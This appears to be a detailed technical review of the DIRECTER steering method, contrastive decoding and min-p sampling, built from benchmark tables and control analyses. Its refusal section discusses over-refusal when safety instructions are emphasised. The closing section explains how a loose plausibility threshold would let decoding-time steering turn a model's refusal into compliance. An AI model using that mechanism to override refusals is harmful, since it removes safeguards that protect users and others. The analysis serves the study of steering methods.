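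LIFBench tests whether a model follows instructions about long inputs, such as to pick an item from a list, extract marked sentences from a document or label a set of documents. A rubric awards points for parts of each answer. Some inputs exceed 100,000 tokens, too many for Kang and Kim's hardware, so they removed the longest and kept a balanced subset of 467 items. The third benchmark, GSM8K-Format, is the set of maths problems with answers in JSON.

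The experiments compare DIRECTER with PASTA, SpotLight and three ways of prompting. Two put asterisks or quotation marks around the instruction, and the third adds worked examples.

| Score | No steering | DIRECTER | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts | 73.5 | 78.8 | 76.5 (tuned PASTA) |
| IFEval, single instructions | 81.5 | 84.8 | 83.6 (tuned SpotLight) |
| LIFBench, lists | 63.4 | 64.4 | 64.3 (asterisks) |
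| LIFBench, one document | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.8 (tuned SpotLight) |
| LIFBench, several documents | 40.9 | 51.7 | 47.8 (tuned PASTA) |
| GSM8K-Format, format | 79.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 (PASTA, recommended setting) |
| GSM8K-Format, task | 82.7 | 86.9 | 87.1 (worked examples) |
| Average | 70.0 | 76.5 | 72.1 (tuned SpotLight) |

DIRECTER comes first on four scores and a close second on the other three. The other methods are much less consistent. PASTA, for instance, achieved near-perfect formatting but made the maths worse in the process.

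The gain is uneven, though. Format accuracy rose by 19.9 points and accounts for 43% of the total improvement, and the task with several documents accounts for another 24%. Without format accuracy, the unsteered model averages 68.4 and DIRECTER averages 72.8. Tuned SpotLight falls slightly below the unsteered model, and the next-best method, putting asterisks around the instruction, averages 69.4.

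Worked examples in the prompt also improve results on GSM8K-Format without steering, and they matched DIRECTER's average of 93.0 over the two scores. Someone who needs JSON answers to one kind of question could add a few examples instead of steering the model. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* cites two evaluations in which prompting and fine-tuning beat steering.

Worked examples lowered the LIFBench average from 57.6 to 51.8, while DIRECTER raised it to 62.0. DIRECTER also needs no examples, which helps when the instruction changes with every request.

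Oddly, emphasising a formatting rule raised the model's maths accuracy. Worked examples produced a similar rise, so the JSON format itself may be responsible. The template requires a step-by-step solution before the answer, and it also makes the final number easy for the scoring program to find. Either could raise task accuracy without any change in the model's arithmetic.

On IFEval, the 5.3-point rise for whole prompts means the model followed every instruction in about 29 more prompts. This increase would fail a standard significance test only if steering had changed the result on more than 200 of the 541 prompts, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out. That seems unlikely, so the improvement on this model is probably real.

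### Smaller gains on other models

Kang and Kim repeated the IFEval test on four more models. These figures average the accuracy for whole prompts and single instructions:

| Model | No steering | DIRECTER | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 (asterisks) |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.9 | 67.1 | 67.8 (worked examples) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.4 | 74.4 | 74.9 (tuned SpotLight) |
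| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 81.8 | 79.9 (tuned PASTA and tuned SpotLight) |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.6 | 83.5 | 81.9 (worked examples) |

The smallest model's gain of 0.3 points is negligible, since it amounts to one or two prompts. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, 380 correct prompts give a score of 70.24% and 379 give 70.06%, so each prompt counts for 0.18 points.

DIRECTER gained between 1.9 and 3.2 points on the three Qwen models. Its largest gain, 4.3 points, came on the model that Kang and Kim used for most of their analysis, so 2 or 3 points is a better guess for a model they have not tried. DIRECTER scored less than a point below worked examples at 3B and less than a point below tuned SpotLight at 7B.

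DIRECTER was more dependable than the other steering methods. Tuned PASTA and tuned SpotLight each scored below the unsteered model on two of the four additional models. DIRECTER never did, although it barely improved on the smallest model's unsteered score.

An artificially low unsteered score would inflate every gain, and Venkateswaran and Contractor had reported a much lower one for Llama 3.1 8B. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* provides a rough outside check for Qwen-2.5-7B. It fine-tuned that model on about 15,000 examples and got strict scores of 70.2% for whole prompts and 77.6% for single instructions, an average of 73.9%. Kang and Kim's 72.4% for the ordinary version, with somewhat more lenient scoring, looks reasonable.

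### What the check adds to the steering

The most direct evidence for the check comes from comparing it with fixed steering strengths. Steering all 32 layers at every step (equivalent to β = 0) did far worse on IFEval than no steering, and the best fixed settings gained only a little. With the check, steering that starts from the same 32 layers gained 4.3 points, so most of that improvement depends on adjusting the strength at each step.

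Kang and Kim found that adding the check also substantially improved PASTA and SpotLight, though DIRECTER remained better overall. Without it, PASTA and SpotLight average 71.1 and 65.5 on IFEval at their recommended settings, below the unsteered model's 77.5.

Some of that improvement is almost automatic, because a check that rejected every steered distribution would bring both methods back to the unsteered model's score of 77.5. Filtered steering has to score above 77.5 to show that it helps the model follow instructions, and it has to reach about 79.9, the score of both methods at their tuned settings, to make tuning unnecessary.

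In one favorable example, the prompt told the model to repeat the request and then write a blog post about public transport. PASTA alone only copied the instruction, but with the check the model repeated the request and then wrote the post. The comparison leaves out the unsteered model's answer, which may have been just as good.

### The choice of layers

Kang and Kim also changed parts of DIRECTER and measured the average IFEval accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

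| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 77.5 |
| DIRECTER | 81.8 |
| Layers in random order | 80.2 ± 0.7 |
| Random tokens instead of the instruction | 79.2 ± 1.1 |
| Ranking reversed, so the most sensitive layers go first | 79.0 |

With the layers in random order, DIRECTER's improvement falls from 4.3 points to 2.7. Ranking the layers adds the other 1.6 points and causes nearly all of the delay before the first token.

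That benefit depends on the formula for sensitivity. Ranking layers by how far steering moves the output of attention gave 79.4, below random order. Measuring straight-line distance instead of the angle between vectors gave 80.5, about the same as random order. Using just one of the formula's two distances gave 81.5, only 0.3 points below using both.

Choosing the best of several formulas on the benchmark used for the headline result tends to overstate how good that formula is. Here, the chosen formula also scored higher than straight-line distance on the other benchmarks. With straight-line distance, the LIFBench average fell from 62.0 to 58.6, and GSM8K-Format fell by 0.6 points for format and 1.8 for the task.

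### Steering the wrong tokens also helps

DIRECTER is supposed to work by directing attention to the instruction, but steering randomly chosen tokens in the prompt still raised accuracy by 1.7 points, or 40% of the full gain. Kang and Kim take this as a sign that DIRECTER is safe to use even when software marks the wrong tokens as the instruction.

One explanation is that random positions often fall inside the instruction. For example, one IFEval prompt asks for two jokes about rockets, then forbids commas and asks for six asterisks between the jokes. The instructions make up about three quarters of its words, so if the random version steers as many tokens as the instruction contains, about the same share of them will be instruction tokens. A better control would steer only tokens outside the instruction.

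Overlap cannot explain another of Kang and Kim's results. They put an instruction to politely refuse risky requests before each prompt in a random fifth of IFEval. That instruction is irrelevant to a prompt asking for jokes about rockets, for example, and they describe the check as suppressing unnecessary steering in such cases. If the check had suppressed the steering completely, accuracy would have stayed at 69.1, its value without steering. Accuracy rose to 71.3 at β = 0.3, 72.9 at β = 0.5 and 74.0 at β = 0.7.

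Assuming they emphasised only the refusal instruction, as they did in their safety test, this is a second case where emphasising the wrong words made the model better at following the instructions being tested. The gain at β = 0.5 amounts to about four prompts out of roughly 108, so it could be chance. But the two results together raise the possibility that part of DIRECTER's gain comes from disturbing the model at uncertain tokens, largely regardless of which words the steering emphasises.

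The results also don't fully support Kang and Kim's claim that a partly wrong instruction span carries no risk of lowering the score below the unsteered one. The average score with random tokens is only about one and a half standard deviations above the unsteered score, and it comes from one model and one benchmark. Some answers can get worse even when the average rises.

### How much does the threshold matter?

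Kang and Kim repeated most of their tests at three values of β. The IFEval rows cover the other four models, and the rest use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | No steering | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-Format, format | 79.2 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K-Format, task | 82.7 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.8 |
| LIFBench, average | 57.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| IFEval, Llama-3.2-1B | 61.3 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 61.4 |
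| IFEval, Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.9 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 66.8 |
| IFEval, Qwen-2.5-7B | 72.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 74.1 |
| IFEval, Qwen-2.5-14B | 81.6 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 82.6 |
| Refusal of risky requests | 59.9 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| Correction of false premises | 94.3 | 97.6 | 96.7 | 98.1 |

Every steered score in the table is higher than the unsteered one, which is good evidence that DIRECTER doesn't depend on a finely tuned threshold. No value of β is best everywhere. On IFEval with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was highest when β was about 0.5.

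Kang and Kim describe the differences between thresholds as modest compared with the gain from DIRECTER, which is true for the maths problems but not for all the tests. On Qwen-2.5-7B, lowering β from 0.7 to 0.3 adds 2.0 points, which equals DIRECTER's gain at β = 0.5 and would put DIRECTER ahead of tuned SpotLight. On LIFBench, most of the gain disappears at β = 0.3, so much of DIRECTER's advantage on long inputs depends on a threshold at the stricter end of this range.

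Some of these differences are probably noise. In a separate test on part of IFEval, Kang and Kim ran each setting three times. The unsteered model averaged 72.6, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs. DIRECTER averaged 75.7 at β = 0.3, 78.2 at β = 0.5 and 77.7 at β = 0.7. With this much variation between runs, a half-point gap between two thresholds is weak evidence that one is better.

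The results for 0.3 to 0.7 also don't show what happens at much looser thresholds. Accuracy falls steeply at β = 0, so the check probably becomes too weak to keep the steering useful somewhere between 0 and 0.3. Contrastive decoding usually uses 0.1, which is in that range.

### Text quality and task fidelity

A program can count the commas in a song but can't judge its quality, so Kang and Kim used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to evaluate the responses. It rated text quality from 1 to 5 and was told to ignore the formatting instructions when deciding whether each response had completed the main task. Task fidelity is the share of responses that did.

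They also had ten trained annotators rate responses to 50 IFEval prompts on the same two measures, without knowing which method had produced each response.

| Method | Quality, model judge | Fidelity, model judge | Quality, people | Fidelity, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.39 | 84.8% | 4.36 | 84.0% |
| Asterisks | 4.43 | 87.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Worked examples | 4.37 | 87.4% | not tested | not tested |
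| PASTA | 4.24 | 81.1% | 4.17 | 81.5% |
| Tuned SpotLight | 4.33 | 85.7% | not tested | not tested |
| DIRECTER | 4.40 | 91.7% | 4.36 | 85.9% |

The model judge's PASTA scores are for the tuned version. Kang and Kim don't specify the setting in the human test.

In both the human and model-judge ratings, DIRECTER leaves average text quality unchanged, while PASTA lowers it. DIRECTER's gain in task fidelity is 6.9 points in the model judge's ratings but only 1.9 in the annotators', or about one prompt in 50. Kang and Kim say the human ratings corroborate the automatic ones. The two sets of ratings do rank the three methods in the same order, but they support the claim that DIRECTER does no harm much better than the claim that it improves the content.

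An average rating could also hide a few very bad responses. One response falling from 4.4 to 1 lowers the average of 100 responses by only 0.034. PASTA's deficit of 0.15 against the unsteered model could come from slightly worse writing everywhere or from about one ruined response in 23. For DIRECTER, the ratings rule out frequent failures, but they would barely change if it garbled one answer in several hundred.

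One published example shows why counting satisfied constraints is not enough. The prompt asks for a song that criticises "We Are Never Ever Getting Back Together" without using the words "Taylor", "Swift" or "Together". The unsteered model breaks the rule by quoting the title in its first line. DIRECTER's song avoids the title and, in the lines Kang and Kim print, all three words. But it arguably does the task less well, because those lines read like an ordinary break-up song, whereas the unsteered version at least comments on the original as "a chart-topper's cry".

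### Refusals and false premises

The last two rows of the threshold table come from the tests that emphasised an added instruction about safety or accuracy. The unsteered model also had this instruction in its prompt.

The 660 refusal prompts come from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of risky requests. The unsteered model handled 395 correctly, and DIRECTER handled between 409 and 421, depending on β. The improvement is small, and DIRECTER still mishandled more than a third of the prompts.

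The prompts all come from 44 safety-related categories, so the test can't show much about whether the model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Safety instructions often increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) removed a one-sentence safety instruction from the prompt of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. Successful attacks rose from 13.8% to 26.5%, but refusals of harmless requests fell from 19.6% to 11.6%. Emphasising such an instruction more strongly could reduce successful attacks but increase needless refusals.

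Kang and Kim tested the refusal instruction on IFEval and accuracy didn't drop, which is somewhat reassuring. But an IFEval prompt such as a request for jokes about rockets is unlikely to be mistaken for something dangerous. A harder test would use harmless requests with alarming wording, the kind with which Venkateswaran and Contractor found needless refusals under SpotLight.

In the false-premise test, the unsteered model corrected the premise in 198 of 210 prompts, which left only 12 to improve. DIRECTER corrected it in 203 to 206. The result is encouraging, but the difference is only five to eight answers, and the counts depend on how gpt-4o-mini classified them.

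### When the instruction isn't marked

Nearly all the IFEval results come from rewritten prompts. Most of the original prompts mix the task with the instructions, so Kang and Kim had gpt-4o-mini put the task first and list the instructions below it. This made it clear exactly which tokens DIRECTER should emphasise. The rewriting didn't make the benchmark easier, as the unsteered model scored 78.3 on the original prompts and 77.5 on the rewritten ones.

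For the original prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to find and copy out the instruction before answering. DIRECTER then scored 80.1, a gain of 1.8 points instead of 4.3. Adding asterisks to the prompt, a very simple change, scored 79.2, only 0.9 points less than DIRECTER. This comparison did not include tuned PASTA or SpotLight.

The model sometimes copied the wrong words when marking the instruction. When a prompt requested a letter "in all lowercase letters" asking a friend to vote, the model marked "ask them to go and vote". DIRECTER would then emphasise the task instead of the formatting rule. Better software for finding instructions might recover some of the lost accuracy. Moving the marked instruction before the task or rewording the text around it barely changed the results, so its position seems to matter little.

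For an ordinary chat prompt, 1.8 points is probably the more realistic estimate. An application developer who writes a fixed set of formatting rules already knows where they are in the prompt, so the improvement could be closer to the larger gain.

### Models and tests still missing

All five models date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) tests a related method, which edits cached values, on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, so testing a larger model is feasible. The results so far don't show a clear trend with size, since the gains on the Qwen models are 3.2 points at 3B, 2.0 at 7B and 1.9 at 14B.

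The choice of benchmark could also matter. IFEval covers 25 types of constraint, many of them simple rules about length, punctuation or capital letters. IFBench covers 58, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes it as newer and more challenging. If a model already follows the common rules, emphasis might help it more with unusual ones, but not if it lacks the ability to follow them.

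No other group appears to have published a replication of DIRECTER. ICLR accepted the paper, but peer reviewers don't normally rerun experiments. Dherin and colleagues leave comparisons with existing steering methods for future work. Kang and Kim have released their code, so another group could repeat the IFEval test on a newer model and add the missing control, which steers only the tokens outside the instruction.

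## Could a plausibility threshold produce gains without any steering or contrast?

A threshold alone can produce gains if the model samples its answers. It removes unlikely tokens, which are more often wrong, and this raises the score on many tasks. Under greedy decoding, the threshold changes nothing because the top token always passes.

Yin, Si and Wang raise this objection in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, against contrastive decoding in models that answer questions about images. Their main benchmark, POPE, consists of questions about whether a named object is in an image, and "Yes" is right half the time. When asked whether one picture contained a mobile phone, LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave "No", the right answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so greedy decoding always answers "No" but plain sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. With the usual β = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.1 × 91.2% = 9.12%.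 The constraint therefore bans "Yes", and sampling always gives the right answer, although the model processes the image exactly as before.

The example is close to the limit of what the constraint can do. With two possible answers and β = 0.1, the constraint bans the less likely answer only when its probability is below 9.1%. It can add at most 9.1 points to the chance of a right answer, and only on questions where the more likely answer already has a probability of about 91% or more. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, the constraint keeps both answers, and sampling still picks the less likely one 30% of the time. If the banned answer is the right one, the constraint lowers accuracy by removing the small chance of sampling it.

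### The constraint on its own

To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues sampled answers with the constraint but without contrast. These are LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracies on POPE questions about images from the GQA dataset. The three sets differ in how the benchmark picks the absent objects: at random, from common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

| Absent objects | Plain sampling | Constraint alone | Visual contrastive decoding | Greedy, no contrast |
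|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.8% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| Popular | 77.3% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| Adversarial | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 80.9% |

Visual contrastive decoding subtracts the model's prediction for a noisy copy of the image. The constraint alone accounts for more than 90% of this method's gain on the popular and adversarial questions, and 57% on the random questions. Yin and colleagues also tested a larger LLaVA and QwenVL. Across all nine combinations of model and question set, the constraint's share ranged from about half to 93%, and visual contrastive decoding always scored slightly higher than the constraint alone. Their claim that the constraint explains nearly all the gains is therefore too strong for this method. They also put the constraint's own gain at about 2.5%, but their table shows 1.2 to 1.6 points.

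The claim fits instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) better. ICD subtracts the model's prediction under a misleading instruction and applies the same constraint. It scored below the constraint alone in all nine combinations, so the subtraction lowered accuracy here.

The most damaging result is in the last column of the table, where greedy decoding without any contrast beat every sampled method by at least 2.8 points. The constraint alone closed only 19% to 29% of the gap between plain sampling and greedy decoding, as expected if the model is less than 91% sure on many questions. When Yin and colleagues added visual contrastive decoding to greedy decoding, accuracy fell to 88.0%, 82.5% and 78.0%.

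They found the same pattern in longer answers:

| Decoding | Captions with an invented object | NoCaps captions | LLaVA-Bench answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 23.2% | 81.4 | 64.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint | 22.4% | 83.1 | 65.3 |
| Sampling with the constraint and visual contrast | 25.8% | 80.9 | 64.2 |
| Greedy | 21.6% | 83.8 | 65.7 |
| Greedy with visual contrast | 25.4% | 81.2 | 64.6 |

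Lower scores are better in the first column, and higher scores are better in the other two. The constraint improved the scores in all three, but adding the contrast more than cancelled the improvement.

### A general shift towards "Yes"

Contrastive decoding did raise some POPE scores under greedy decoding, where the constraint can't explain the gain. On random questions about images from COCO, another collection, visual contrastive decoding raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's score from 87.1% to 88.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a change in how often the model answers "Yes". With a noisy image, the model misses objects and answers "No" more often, so subtracting that prediction pushes the final answer towards "Yes".

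Whether the push toward "Yes" helps depends on how often the model answers "Yes" without the contrast. On the COCO questions, it answered "Yes" 39.2% of the time, below the correct share of 50%, and the contrast raised this to 46.4%. On the adversarial GQA questions, it already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. The contrast raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

To show that such a gain doesn't require reading the image better, they built a deliberately crude alternative that answers "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. It scored 89.6% on the random COCO questions, a percentage point higher than visual contrastive decoding.

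*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visual contrastive decoding changed the log-odds of "Yes" on each question. A useful correction would lower the log-odds when the object is absent. Among questions that LLaVA-v1.5-7B answered "Yes", the method raised them by 3.60 on average when the object was present and by 3.32 when it was absent. It shifted 96.5% of the wrong answers further in the wrong direction.

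They then replaced the contrast with a single constant added to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question. The best constant reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.9% for the best of three contrastive methods. This comparison favors the constant because they chose it on the same questions they scored. A fairer test sets the constant to the average amount by which each method changes the log-odds of "Yes". For visual contrastive decoding, this raised accuracy from 85.0% to 86.5%, so the variation in that change from question to question, which is supposed to carry the information about the image, made the method's answers worse. For instruction contrastive decoding, using the constant lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

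### Why the threshold matters more in captions

Bendre and colleagues also had three models describe 500 images in detail and counted the captions that mentioned an object not in the image. Self-introspective decoding (SID), in the fourth row, subtracts the prediction the model makes when it is given only the parts of the image it attends to least.

| Decoding | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
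|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Greedy, no contrast | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

On the two newer models, the constraint alone closed more than 90% of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding for captions, far more than for the yes-or-no questions. This is probably because captions are longer. If sampling has a 1% chance of drawing a bad unlikely token at each step, it will draw at least one in 63% of 100-token captions, and a single invented object makes a caption count as a failure by this measure. A threshold that removes those tokens reduces this risk at every step.

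The constrained captions were not close copies of the greedy ones, though. Bendre and colleagues measured the share of distinct tokens that two answers have in common, using 60 questions from LLaVA-Bench. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the overlap with the greedy answer was 0.34 under plain sampling, 0.41 at β = 0.1 and 0.97 at β = 1. They note that constrained answers at β = 0.1 were closer to greedy answers than to other samples, but so were unconstrained answers. "Near-greedy" therefore describes the scores at β = 0.1 better than it describes the wording. Removing the least likely tokens seems to bring much of the benefit of greedy decoding while still allowing fairly varied wording.

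Self-introspective decoding is an exception on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, where it beat the constraint alone by 1.6 points. That lead could easily be due to chance, because with 500 captions and a rate near 50%, each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points. The 7.7-point drop from the constraint on Qwen is less likely to be.

In a last control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with random noise of similar average and spread, and kept the constraint. On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, 57.2% of captions contained an invented object under visual contrastive decoding, compared with 51.4% under noise matched to it. The figures for self-introspective decoding and its matched noise were 51.8% and 51.5%. Both noise versions also produced fewer such captions than the constraint alone (53.4%). Noise has no obvious way of removing invented objects, so this is another reason not to read much into differences of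 two points.

### Looking at the contrast before any filtering

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that the constraint distorts the usual scores but find that some contrastive methods correct errors. They ran four methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, once with β at 0.1 and once with β at 0, which turns the constraint off. With the constraint on, all four produced descriptions with fewer nonexistent objects and scored better on POPE.

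This result supports the objection less directly than sampling with the constraint alone does. Removing the constraint also lets in implausible tokens that the subtraction can score too highly, which ruined the text when Li and colleagues removed the constraint from contrastive decoding. The improvement therefore comes partly from less random sampling and partly from repairing damage done by the contrast.

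On POPE, Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds of answer:

| Method | Says "Yes" when the object is present | Says "Yes" when it is absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 72.9% | 7.0% | 82.9% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

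The second and third rows show the shift towards "Yes" that Yin and colleagues described. AvisC, which subtracts a prediction based only on the parts of the image that receive unusually high attention, improved on both kinds of question. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that it actually suppresses errors.

But a threshold can produce that pattern too. For the random COCO questions, Yin and colleagues report the accuracy and the overall share of "Yes" answers with and without the constraint during sampling. Since half the questions have the answer "Yes", those figures imply that the constraint alone raised correct "Yes" answers from 73.4% to 75.2% and cut false ones from 6.2% to 4.4%, about as large an improvement as AvisC's.

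The better evidence comes from the CONCOR benchmark. Each of its 2,000 main questions gives an image and five objects, only one of which is in the image. Chen and colleagues compared raw logits, before any filtering, to measure whether the contrast raised the right option's logit relative to the average wrong one. They asked each question with the options in five different orders and counted it as correct if the model was right at least three times.

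| Method | Questions where the contrast favoured the right option | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | none | 71.1% | none | none |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

Visual contrastive decoding failed here, as it did in the other two studies. The other three methods fixed many more errors than they added, so the objection applies to some contrastive methods more than others. AvisC also gave a positive average correction on all four models tested. Instruction contrastive decoding was much less dependable, and on the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP it cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

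Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC, and their results for self-introspective decoding are closer to these than their conclusion suggests. Among the ten most likely tokens at each step on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the method raised 58.7% of those naming objects in the image and lowered 61.2% of those naming absent objects. None of the other eight pairings of model and method separated the two groups as clearly in the right direction.

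Even with raw logits, a gain could come from the contrast simply sharpening the probabilities. Suppose the original logits of a right and a wrong option are 2 and 1, and an uninformed second prediction gives both 0. The contrast doubles the original logits and subtracts the second set, which gives 4 and 2. The chance of sampling the right option rises from 73% to 88%, exactly as it would if the temperature were halved. The main CONCOR comparison samples its answers, so sharpening could explain part of its gain. A 12-point gain seems too large for that alone, particularly since the majority count already evens out some of the randomness. Greedy decoding without contrast would be the right baseline for checking this.

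### Min-p sampling

Min-p sampling is a test of the threshold alone in ordinary text, because it uses the relative cut-off without a second prediction. Nguyen and colleagues note its resemblance to contrastive decoding's constraint.

One of their examples is a sentence about rainbows that ends after "dispersion of". At temperature 3, the model gives "light" a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. With β = 0.1 the cut-off is 3.44%, so "water" is narrowly excluded. Min-p then rescales the two remaining probabilities to sum to one, which gives "light" 80.9% and "sunlight" 19.1%.

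The effect on grade-school maths can be large. These are accuracies for Mistral 7B, with top-p sampling for comparison:

| Temperature | Plain sampling | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.6% | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 17.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% |

At temperature 1, the threshold added 13 points without any steering or contrast. But lowering the temperature of plain sampling from 1.0 to 0.7 added 12 points, which means a setting that every sampler already has can provide much of the benefit.

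On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, min-p scored 26.3% at temperature 2 and plain sampling scored 5.8%. Guessing would score 25%. Min-p was useful because it kept the model producing valid answers at a temperature where plain sampling often failed to, but the model hardly did better than chance at any temperature.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025) disputes the claim that min-p improves quality or diversity over other samplers. It reports that the original human evaluation left out data and used incorrect statistical tests. In the comparisons judged by a language model, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as plain sampling. The min-p paper published the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). A later version gives 50.43% for top-p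 and keeps 52.01% for min-p.

Nguyen and colleagues' human ratings also show little benefit at ordinary settings. At temperature 1, people rated the quality of stories from plain sampling 7.96 out of 10 and those from the looser min-p setting 8.02, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. The gap was wider at temperature 3, where plain sampling scored 6.83 and min-p 7.57.

*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* concludes from its re-analysis that samplers perform about equally well when tuned equally, but it calls for more research before treating this as settled. It says min-p may help at high temperatures, where all the scores are worse. Other researchers still treat min-p as a leading method. *Top-H Decoding*, for instance, calls it the state of the art and reports improving on it by up to 25.63% in creative writing.

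This makes an untuned sampler a weak baseline for any method that includes a threshold. It doesn't undermine the narrower finding that a threshold can greatly improve plain sampling at a fixed temperature.

### What carries over to steering

Kang and Kim used greedy decoding in all their experiments, for both the unsteered model and DIRECTER. A threshold without steering would have produced the same answers as the unsteered model, so DIRECTER's gain can't come from the threshold making decoding greedy.

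Steering might still raise scores through a general shift in answers that suits the benchmark regardless of the instruction. For example, a push towards "Yes" helps on questions that a model answers "No" too often. The gain from steering random prompt tokens is consistent with this. A stricter control would follow Bendre and colleagues in replacing the steering with a random disturbance of the same size, while keeping the plausibility check.

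Under sampling, the answer depends on the implementation. DIRECTER as published bans no tokens, so its check doesn't make sampling less random in the way Yin and colleagues describe. Adding a ban on implausible tokens would reintroduce that effect and would probably raise scores even without steering.

Steering by itself could also make sampling less random. Suppose a token that follows the instruction has a probability of 0.60, one that breaks it has 0.35, and steering raises the first to 0.90. Greedy decoding picks the first token with or without steering. Sampling picks something else 40% of the time without steering and 10% with it. Steering would therefore improve the sampled outputs' score on an instruction-following benchmark, even though greedy decoding would have avoided the error without steering.

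A fair test under sampling would therefore compare the full method with plain sampling and three other controls:

| Control | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| The threshold without steering | How much steering adds once the unlikely tokens are gone |
| Greedy decoding without steering | Whether the method beats a simpler and cheaper alternative |
| Steering without the threshold | How much the threshold adds to steering |

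The threshold control should ban tokens at the same β as the full method. For DIRECTER without a ban, this control is plain sampling, because an unsteered distribution always passes its own check. In that case, the most important controls are greedy decoding and plain sampling at a tuned temperature.

The captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B show how much these controls can change the assessment of a method. Visual contrastive decoding improved modestly on plain sampling, cutting the share of captions with an invented object from 31.2% to 28.8%. The threshold without the contrast lowered the share to 23.5%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 22.8% with a single run of the model per token.

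## Which bad tokens does the check let through, and which good ones does it block?

The plausibility check can block a good token, which leaves a mistake uncorrected, or admit a bad one. Kang and Kim did not label individual decisions as right or wrong, so any estimate of these errors has to come from the rule itself and from research on related methods.

### A refusal that steering cannot reach

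Suppose an application emphasises an instruction to refuse harmful requests, but the unsteered model is about to comply with one. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to the token that begins compliance, 0.06 to the first word of a refusal, and 0.04 to the rest of the vocabulary combined. At β = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.45, so the refusal token fails the check however strongly steering favours it. The skip test detects this in advance, so DIRECTER does not try to steer.

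To admit the refusal, β would have to be 0.06 / 0.90 or lower, which is about 0.067. At this particular step the looser threshold does no harm, because the remaining tokens share 0.04 and none of them can reach the cut-off of 0.06. But the same β applies at every other step of every answer:

| Top unsteered probability | Most tokens that can pass at β = 0.5 | Most tokens that can pass at β = 0.067 |
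|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 23 |
| 0.10 | 19 | 136 |

In the capitals example, the cut-off would fall from 0.20 to 0.027. "Here" would pass, and "ALL", at 0.02, would only narrowly fail.

The looser threshold, β = 0.067, also lets steering replace a refusal with compliance when the two probabilities are swapped, so that the model is 90% likely to begin a refusal. A threshold of β = 0.5 prevents this.

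Models often begin refusals with high confidence. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and testing dialogue agents, reports that the first token "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. On harmless requests, the most likely first token, "Here", averaged only 0.26. "I" is a typical first word of a refusal. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of 91 refusals under greedy decoding opened with "I'm sorry, but I". When "I" has a probability of 0.95, no other token can pass the check at β = 0.5, or even at β = 0.067.

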